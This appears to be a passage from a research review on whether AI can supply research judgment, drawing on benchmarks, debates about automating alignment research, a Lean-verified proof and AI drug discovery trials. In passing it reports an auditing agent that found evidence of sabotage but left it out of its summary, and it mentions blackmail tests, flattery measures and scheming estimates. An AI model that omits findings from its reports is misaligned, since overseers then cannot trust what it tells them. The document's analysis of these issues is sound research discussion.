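Researchers could test a model's judgment directly on past mistakes. For example, they could describe Anthropic's first training against blackmail and ask the model to predict its effect on both the blackmail test and the separate audits. They would need cases the model hadn't read about, and enough cases where the measure proved sound to keep the model from doing well by distrusting everything.

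### Weighing a body of evidence

Tests of how well models weigh evidence cover only parts of that skill. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning on questions that experiments can't settle. The largest contains 1,461 arguments against positions in areas such as philosophy and AI risk. A model rates each argument and scores higher the closer its ratings are to those of experts. The experts judged, among other things, whether an argument attacks something central to the position, whether the attack succeeds and whether the argument's claims are correct (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2026).

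The second test checks whether a model's answers are logically consistent. If the model assigns a higher probability to two claims together than to one of them alone, at least one of its answers is wrong, whether or not the claims are true. The third test consists of questions about decisions in which other agents can predict the model's choice.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score in August 2026, at 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Scores have risen fairly steadily since late 2024 and show no sign of levelling off. On this evidence, AI is improving at judging single arguments, at least by the standards of a small group of experts. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments.

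No one has tested whether a model can combine many arguments and results into one estimate of risk, but some smaller findings suggest weaknesses. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the strongest human experts measured how much a result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The auditing agent that found evidence of sabotage but left it out of its summary also failed at combining its results.

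An agent can easily learn to repeat an experiment, and doing so takes few resources. Deciding how far ten studies share a weakness is much harder because it requires judging the theory behind them. Testing an agent's ability to do this would require sets of studies where the right answer later became known, and alignment research has few of those.

### Can volume make up for poor taste?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that automated research may not need human-level taste. Leike's immediate goal is a model as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example with the performance gap recovered (PGR) and automated audits. If taste remains a bottleneck, Leike suggests letting models try many things, including ones a better researcher would skip, then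 filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments several times.

How well this works depends on why bad results look good. Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings, of which 20 are real advances. Another 49 look just as good through luck, and 49 more because of a flaw in the measure, so only 17% of the promising findings are real. Repeating the experiments removes nearly all the lucky ones and raises the share to 29%, but the 49 that look good because of the flaw pass every time. With ten times as many findings, the team would have 200 real advances and 490 false ones after replication. If the measure had no such flaw, replication would leave almost only real advances, and Leike's plan would work very well.

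Leike also points out that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time. If that fraction is 5% and AI does everything else almost instantly, the same people could complete 20 times as many projects. They would then spend all their time on judgment and couldn't go any faster without help with it. They would also have to make 20 times as many decisions without making them any worse.

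Africa expects that remaining work to be the bottleneck. By their own account, three of the five research programmes it considers haven't yet found precise questions to work on, so more agents to run experiments would not help them much. A model can suggest twenty ways to define a vague worry, but somebody has to recognise which one captures it. Africa expects AI to make this work perhaps twice as productive, and concludes that funders should back senior researchers with good judgment instead of people to implement ideas.

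Leike and Africa disagree less than it first appears. In the areas Leike lists as measurable, people have already done the work Africa has in mind. PGR exists because researchers turned a worry about supervising smarter systems into a number. Agents then improved that number very quickly, as both would have predicted. They disagree about how much of the remaining work can be turned into numbers, and who will do it.

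The evidence since March supports Africa only in part. Models now design experiments better than experts on some tasks, which Africa expected to come before formalization. But nobody has tested whether models can reliably formalize a new concern, so the rest of the prediction is unconfirmed. Africa also allowed for a sudden change if researchers found new ways to check formalizations, such as tools that quickly derive testable predictions from a proposed definition.

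#### Learning from human approval

Leike also suggests training models on examples of good research taste. One objection is that a model trained on human approval inherits human error. TASTE provides some evidence of this. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often used crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. The examples improved some models' scores and lowered others'.

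The objection doesn't apply to mistakes that researchers make independently. A model trained on many researchers' verdicts could be more accurate than any one researcher, because their individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose all their mistakes were independent. The initial agreement of 53% would then imply that each researcher picks the better proposal 62% of the time, and a majority of 25 would be right about 89% of the time. Errors that most of the researchers share would remain, and training would make the model more confident in them.

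A reader commenting on Leike's post adds that this judgment is hard to isolate and check. An agent decides what to plot, which patterns to mention and how to organise the code, so a subtle bias could enter at almost any step. The reader also warns that training will rely more on people's preferences as models surpass human abilities, because there will be fewer examples of good human work to anchor them.

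#### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics shows what AI can achieve when its results don't depend on people's approval. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026, after finding it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was written in Lean, so a computer could check every step and nobody had to trust Claude's or Alpöge's taste. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

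The problem was also well defined, because Bernhard Riemann had stated the conjecture precisely in 1859 and mathematicians wanted a proof of that exact statement. Claude therefore had both a reliable check and a precise question. Alignment researchers have neither when they try to find out whether a future system will be honest.

### What AI has done for judgment in drug discovery

Drug companies have used AI to design molecules and choose targets for about a decade, so clinical trials can begin to show whether it has improved their decisions. A 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, summarised in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, covered 75 compounds from companies built around AI. In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded (87.5%), well above the usual 40% to 65%, but in Phase II only four of ten did.

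*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the contrast to what each phase tests. Success in Phase I depends mostly on the molecule, while success in Phase II also depends on whether a theory about the disease is correct. On this reading, AI has become good at making molecules but no better at picking theories. Even so, if Phase II success stayed at 40%, raising Phase I success from 65% to 87.5% would get about a third more candidates through both phases.

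Even the Phase I advantage may owe less to AI than it seems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports the criticism that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, many of the results came from the companies themselves, and "AI-discovered" can mean anything from using AI for one step to using it throughout the process.

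The Phase II figure is too uncertain to show much in either direction. With four successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a comparison by PitchBook, a financial data company, between the 40% and a lower industry average of 29%. But if the true rate were 29%, four or more successes in ten would happen by luck about a third of the time. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more recent figure of 45%, also based on limited data.

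#### Late-stage results

Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, accepts that AI-developed drugs haven't yet shown a higher success rate, because too few have finished late-stage trials (City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026)). Insilico's rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is the clearest test of whether AI can choose a target, because the company credits AI with both finding the target and designing the drug. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase IIa trial of 71 patients in which rentosertib did well. A Phase III trial with 320 patients began in September 2026 and should run until the end of 2029.

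The most advanced success is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought for $4 billion. In two Phase III trials, 33% and 25% of patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against about 1% on placebo (Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026)). In a later trial, over 35% of patients on zasocitinib had clear skin, more than two and a half times the rate for Sotyktu, a rival drug (BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*). The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

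Zasocitinib acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, so its success shows how much a better molecule can achieve against a target already known to work, but is weak evidence that AI can find new targets. Some people also dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and that the FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug by October 2026.

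Several other candidates failed in trials with patients. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but it got no further than an early trial. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit (*AI in Drug Discovery*). Most drugs fail, so a few failures don't show that AI chooses badly.

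#### Forecasting trials

Some companies now use AI to predict the results of whole trials, which is a more direct test of judgment. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, the start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials in July 2026, before the results were known. It was right about five of the first six, including the failure of a drug from which Novartis had expected $5 billion a year in sales. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well 11% of the time, so the record is promising but far too short to show skill. Each forecast can be clearly checked within months or a few years, though, unlike a forecast of how an AI system will behave in ten years.

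Investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure, according to a McKinsey report cited by KSL. Companies spent it mainly where the technology already works best, such as designing molecules, and much less on showing that a drug helps patients, which is the main bottleneck.

Scannell expects AI to help most where the underlying biological model is sound. In an interview with Decoding Bio, Scannell praised companies that first find tests that capture the right biology, often using human data, and then use AI to get more out of them. Scannell advises some of these companies and so has an interest in praising them. But the argument fits the trial results so far, in which the strongest success came from a target doctors already knew to be good. Scannell also thinks a shortage of data often limits predictions in biology more than weak algorithms do,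 and that producing new data is slow. Wang and colleagues found something similar in AI research, where records of past experiments helped more than a better model did.

### Improving judgment without ground truth

AI should keep getting better at predicting the results of experiments, because every experiment provides a correct answer to learn from, even if no one knows whether a method would keep a future system safe. Better predictions only make research more efficient at whatever the experiments measure.

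Models can get better at choosing between research proposals, up to a point. They can learn not to misread proposals, overlook earlier work or change their choice when the proposals appear in a different order, and researchers can check for these errors without knowing which proposal is better. To improve the models further, a team could carry out both proposals in a sample of cases and train the models on the results. But someone would have to decide which project turned out better, and in alignment that decision usually relies on another proxy.

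Consistency checks can improve how models weigh evidence, since they expose contradictions on any subject. Developers can also reward models for finding planted errors of the kind Carlsmith suggests. Neither method can show that a model gives the right weight to an untested theory. For example, one model could put the chance of scheming at 1% and another at 30%, and both could be consistent.

Judging measures is the hardest part of research judgment to improve, because a measure is good only if it tracks an outcome that researchers often can't observe. But researchers can often prove that a measure is bad. If an agent finds a training method that improves a model's score on a flattery test while the model still flatters people, anyone can read the conversations and confirm the flaw. A developer could reward one group of agents for finding flaws in the measures that another group uses, and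 replace each measure that fails. A measure that passes might still be wrong about situations nobody has tried, but drug companies had no machine that could look for flaws in their assays.
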